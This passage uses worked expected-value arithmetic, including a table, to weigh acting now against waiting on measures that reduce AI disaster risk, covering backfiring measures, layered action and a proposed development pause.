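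Waiting to act is worthwhile if the benefit of knowing more outweighs any loss in effectiveness from the delay. Suppose that the risk of an AI disaster is 10 percent and that only one of several possible measures would reduce it, by half. We have a 40 percent chance of picking the right measure now and would have an 80 percent chance later, but by then it may not work as well.

| Choice | Chance of picking the right measure | Risk it removes | Expected gain |
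|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 40% | 5 points | 2 points |
| Wait, and the measure has become weak | 80% | 1 point | 0.8 points |
| Wait, and the measure still works fully | 80% | 5 points | 4 points |

Waiting doubles our chance of choosing well, so waiting is better if the measure keeps more than half of its effect. If we don't know whether the late measure will remove the full five points or only one, we should wait only if the chance of the full effect is above 37.5 percent. A lock-in or a disaster before then would eliminate the gain from waiting.

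The example so far assumes that a wrong measure does no harm. If a wrong measure now would raise the risk by 2 points, the expected gain from acting now falls from 2 points to 0.8, the same as the gain from waiting for the weakened measure. Because early measures can backfire, we have a reason to prefer those that are unlikely to do damage, such as reporting incidents or protecting model weights.

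We may also be able to act both now and later. Suppose we pick a harmless measure now and, if it turns out to be wrong, add another later with an 80 percent chance of choosing correctly. The expected gain is about 2.5 points if the late measure is weak and 4.4 points if it still works fully. Either way, this is better than only waiting, provided the first attempt is cheap and doesn't use up the money or political support needed for the second.

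A pause in development might let knowledge grow while the technology is still easy to steer. The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to halt all work on the most advanced AI, and its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that this would give Congress time to write good laws. Suppose a pause raised our chance of picking the right measure from 40 to 50 percent. If that measure still cut the risk by five percentage points, the expected gain would rise from 2 points to 2.5. But if rivals used the time to build systems that the measure didn't cover, so that it cut the risk by only four points, the expected gain would be 2 points, the same as without a pause.
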